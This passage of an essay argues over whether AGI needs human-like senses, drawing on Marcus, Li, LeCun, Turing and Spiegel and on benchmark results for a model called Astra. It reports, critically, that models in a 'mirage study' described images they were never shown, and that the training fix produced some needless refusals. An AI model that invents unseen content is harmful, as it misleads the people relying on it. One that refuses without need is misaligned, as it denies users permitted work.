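Marcus made a more practical argument, based on work and daily life. In March 2026, he responded to the mirage study, in which models described pictures they hadn't been given, with "AGI this stuff ain't." He listed jobs that depend on visual understanding, including architect, cartographer, civil engineer, film editor and urban planner, and thought they were probably safe until someone invented entirely new techniques. He also thought nobody should trust a home robot that couldn't understand what it saw.

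The mirage study is weak support for Marcus's view. It exposed flaws in benchmarks and showed that models tend to make things up, but the same models did much better when they had the images. Scores on the test of everyday scenes are better evidence, but they don't show that a new technique is needed. OpenAI's best score on that test rose steeply within 2026.

In *From Words to Worlds*, Fei-Fei Li (2025), who led the creation of the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, gives more everyday examples, such as parking a car, catching a set of keys and pouring coffee while half asleep. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and argues that they can't drive cars or guide robots in homes and hospitals without a better grasp of physical space.

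Some of her evidence is out of date. She wrote in November 2025 that leading models rarely beat chance at judging distance, orientation and size, and that they couldn't navigate mazes. Since then, several models have come close to adults on BabyVision's puzzles with the help of code, and Astra has answered about half of the questions about physical space on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* correctly, far more than it would by guessing. Her broader point still holds, because people got nearly all of those questions right.

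### Does understanding need contact with the world?

Li also writes that perceiving and acting drove the evolution of intelligence, and that spatial intelligence supports human thought even about abstract subjects. If that were true of every mind, a model with weak sight couldn't be strong at anything else, however well it seemed to do.

One of Li's examples is Eratosthenes, who worked out the size of the Earth in ancient Greece. When the sun cast no shadow in Syene, it cast one in Alexandria at an angle of about 7 degrees. Since a full circle is 360 degrees, the Earth's circumference had to be about 360/7, or 51, times the distance between the two cities. A language model can do that division instantly. The hard part was realising that a shadow could be used to measure the planet, and Li argues that this kind of insight grows out of living in a physical world.

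Recent results count against the claim that machines, like people, need spatial intelligence to reason abstractly. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. If its abstract reasoning depended on spatial intelligence, its mathematics should have been about as uneven as its understanding of scenes. A defender of Li could answer that Astra gained the benefits of spatial intelligence by learning from the writings of people who had it. But that would still mean a machine can gain many of those benefits without first learning to see well.

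Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern computer vision, rests his case partly on the amount of data. He multiplies the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake by the capacity of the optic nerves. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, sets out the calculation). For two eyes, that gives

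$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}.$$

This is roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models, which would take a person half a million years to read. According to Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

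A byte from the eye carries less new information than a byte of text, though, because most of what a child sees hardly changes from one second to the next, while people write text to tell each other something new. LeCun also says that blind children get their data through touch, but doesn't say how much. If touch supplies far less and blind children still grow up just as intelligent, the amount of data can't be what matters. Today's leading models don't learn from text alone, yet they still see less well than people.

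LeCun's main complaint is about prediction, not eyesight. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he described what he calls a world model. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world now and $a_t$ an action that the system imagines taking. A world model *f* predicts what comes next:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

Someone carrying a full cup can foresee that it would slide off a sloping shelf and choose the table instead. A system with a model that predicts the results of its actions can compare possible actions in the same way before it acts. LeCun said in April 2026 that almost no AI agents could make such predictions, and that language systems were "completely helpless" in the physical world.

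That claim was too strong even for language models, at least by the autumn. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote programs that predicted how guards would move and checked the predictions against what happened. Marcus, who has argued for nearly ten years that AI needs explicit world models, saw this as vindication but added that nobody knows how robust the ability is. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in most of its attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. The games are small grids with fixed rules, and the humanoid tasks involved no real objects, so neither result shows that the models understand the physical world as people do.

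LeCun and Li each have a company that builds an alternative to language models. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so both sides have a large financial interest in the answer.

### The case against

Alan Turing's 1950 paper is the classic source for the view that a mind needs no particular senses. Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes it. The questioner can't see or hear who is answering, so the machine needs neither a face nor a voice. Turing also discussed how a machine might learn as a child does, and wasn't worried that it might lack eyes or legs. He cited the deaf and blind author Helen Keller to show that education needs only some form of two-way communication.

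He still thought the senses could be useful. At the end of the paper, he also suggested giving a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teaching it English, and he recommended trying both approaches.

Brockman says reading Turing's paper drew him to AI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he praises Turing for replacing an undefined word with a test, but his own announcement used an undefined word and included no test.

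In February 2026, seven months before Astra, four professors made a more careful case in the journal *Nature*. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued that current AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards, provided that we make fair comparisons and avoid judging everything by human features (Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the main passage). By that principle, requiring human sight and hearing could be a bias, much like denying that people are intelligent because they can't find their way by echo as bats do.

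A definition can also leave out the senses for practical reasons. Someone who cares about scientific discovery can define AGI by the quality of a system's thought, and someone who cares about employment can define it by the share of work a system can do, as OpenAI's charter does.

Blind people and deaf people plainly have general intelligence, so neither sight nor hearing can be necessary for it. It would therefore be strange to deny that a machine has general intelligence just because it sees poorly. People find this argument the most persuasive, and it doesn't require a definition of general intelligence.

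### How good is the comparison with blindness?

The comparison with blindness refutes the view that general intelligence requires every human sense. It doesn't show that a model's mistakes with pictures are harmless, because those mistakes differ from blindness in several ways.

Blindness usually keeps visual information from reaching the mind, whereas a model receives the picture. Its encoder may capture the important details, but the model still fails to use them and gives the wrong answer, as happened with the five-legged dogs.

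Defenders of the comparison can point to visual agnosia, a condition, usually following brain damage, in which people with working eyes can't recognise what they see. These patients receive the information but fail to use it. Nobody concludes that they have lost their general intelligence, because they can still recognise a key by touch and discuss it sensibly.

Whether a model is in a similar position depends on whether its weakness extends beyond sight or hearing. Muse Spark's trouble with spoken conversations was largely confined to listening, since most of it went away when the model worked from its own transcripts. It is less clear whether the failures with everyday scenes are confined to sight. Many seem to come from missing or misreading what a scene implies, and some of those might be failures of common sense that would also appear in text.

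To find out whether models misread social scenes because of weak sight or weak reasoning, researchers could give them the same scenes in words. GPT-5 did well on short written stories about what people believe or want, which suggests that its social reasoning is sound when it has the facts. But a writer mentions a dropped handkerchief because it matters to the story, so the model doesn't have to pick it out. A fair description would also have to include the curtains, the other guests and dozens of other irrelevant details that are just as visible.

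Blind people also learn about the world by hearing, touching and moving about. A blind child who drops a cup learns what happens next, and Helen Keller learned language through touch. Blind and deaf people therefore show that a mind can do without sight or without hearing, but they don't show that it can do without all contact with the physical world. LeCun's argument allows for this, since he names touch as the substitute for sight in blind children.

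This reply is stronger against a model trained only on text than against GPT-6 Astra, which can process images and use computers. Astra can try something, see the result and try again, at least on a screen. LeCun and OpenAI would disagree about whether that is enough contact.

A more troubling difference is that models can describe things they were never shown as if they had seen them, as they did in the mirage study. An engineer helping a customer with a boiler over the phone can't see it either, but asks what colour the warning light is. Making up an answer is a failure to recognise that information is missing. This is a stronger objection to general intelligence than poor eyesight, because the same failure could spoil work of any kind, including legal advice about a file the model had never been given.

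It may also be easier to fix, since training on blank and mismatched pictures made such answers much rarer, though it caused some needless refusals. The models in the mirage study were older than Astra.

The comparison with blindness can also be taken too far. People with severe amnesia are still intelligent, and so are people who can't do arithmetic or learn to read. If a system needed no ability that some intelligent person lacks, it could lack memory, arithmetic, reading, sight and hearing all at once and still count as generally intelligent. The human examples support only the narrower claim that a mind that is strong in most ways can be general despite a serious gap. On that reading, weak sight matters less for a system that has few other weaknesses. GPT-5 was not such a system, since it couldn't store long-term memories.

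Finally, we judge people and products for different purposes. We don't consider blind people less intelligent because they can't read an X-ray, but a hospital still wouldn't hire them to do it. The example of blind people is therefore relevant to an AGI claim about the capacity to think, but not to one about which jobs a system can take over, since a system that can't read X-rays can't take over the job of reading them.

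### Would better senses be enough?

Most of this argument assumes that a model with human-level sight and hearing would at least be closer to AGI. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that adding senses to a language model is the wrong approach altogether. He says that a true AGI must also be able to repair a car, untie a knot and cook, and that joining separate systems for text, images and actions won't produce one.

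Spiegel first argues that skill with language can hide a lack of understanding. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but people reject it because they know fridges are bigger than apples. A system given enough text could reject it without any idea of size, by learning a rule that lets the word "apple" go inside "fridge" but not the reverse. He suspects that language models work largely through huge numbers of such rules.

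The best-known evidence against Spiegel's view comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on lists of legal moves, then found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal state. The model seemed to have built a representation of the board without ever seeing one. Spiegel replies that Othello, unlike sweeping a floor, can be done with pen and paper, because a list of moves determines the whole position. No description determines everything about a kitchen. He adds that the model had partly learned shortcuts that don't hold in every game.

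Spiegel objects to multimodal models because their designers decide in advance how to divide up experience. People read a street sign with the same eyes that see the street, but a typical model receives text and images through different channels, which its training must connect. The connection is never one to one, since a photograph can have a short or long caption and a robot could carry out one instruction with many different movements. He argues that a shared internal representation leaves out details that separate parts of the system have to fill in, so the model's concepts may not be consistent from one form of input to another.

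The experimental evidence is mixed. Most of the small models that had to combine facts from text, sound and diagrams did badly, as Spiegel would expect, but the performance of one hardly dropped. The model that got better at text puzzles after training on coloured shapes shows that learning in one form can improve performance in another.

Spiegel would prefer a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, moving about and handling objects. He wants it all to be learned by acting in an environment, so that differences between the senses emerge on their own. He concedes that this would be less efficient and may have little commercial appeal while the current approach keeps solving commercial problems. There is also far less data about bodies in action than text.

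If Spiegel is right, a perfect score on every picture test wouldn't show that a model was close to AGI. His essay gives good reasons to doubt that joining the modalities will be easy, but they don't justify his prediction that the approach is sure to fail in the near term. The shared representations he criticises have also kept improving. A physical test, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, would test his view more fairly than another set of photographs.

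### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on what the models can do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* article, objects more to its question than to its argument, and points out that the four professors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The two phrases can set very different standards. A ten-year-old has general intelligence in the everyday sense, but doesn't match the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of artificial general intelligence. Someone could therefore accept the first label for Astra and reject the second without contradiction.

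In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also accuse the *Nature* article of changing the standard. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including new ones, and that high benchmark scores don't establish this. They cite a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many environments. By that standard, a system that misreads pictures is less intelligent because it will fail in more environments, but the definition sets no threshold below which a system stops being intelligent.

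LeCun calls AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. That view fits poorly with using human senses to measure generality, though he can still say that machines fall short of people, or of cats. Huang sets a low bar for AGI. Earlier in 2026, he said that it had already arrived, by which he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

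The main claims divide roughly as follows.

| Claim | Kind of dispute | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra infers less from everyday scenes than people do | Fact | *Humanity's Sixth Sense* already shows it |
| Text alone can't teach a system how the physical world behaves | Fact | Tests of physical prediction on a model trained only on text |
| Joining modalities won't produce human-level physical skill | Fact | Trials of joined models on repairs, cooking and similar tasks |
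| A system with poor sight can do most valuable work | Fact, once we agree what is valuable | Trials across a fair sample of jobs |
| AGI must see and hear as well as a typical adult | Words | A choice of definition |
| Blind people show that sight is optional for AGI | Mostly words | A decision on whether AGI means a capacity to think or a range of tasks |

A definition of general intelligence can still be a poor choice. Johnson points out that a definition based on economic value involves a judgement about what is worth doing, and puts productivity ahead of care and ethical judgement. A definition that ignores sight is reasonable for predicting progress in mathematics, but would be of little use to a hospital or a city's road department. Anyone who reads "AGI" in a headline is also likely to assume that the system can describe what is happening in a photograph.

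Brockman's claim is hard to refute mainly because he attached no tasks to it. He later wrote that the world was entering the AGI era whether people dated it to this model, the last one or the next one, which makes it even harder to say what evidence could count against him. Marcus and Brundage chose their tasks three years before the deadline and agreed to let a panel of judges decide. If a system can't follow an unfamiliar film by the end of 2027, it will have failed that task, however people define AGI by then.
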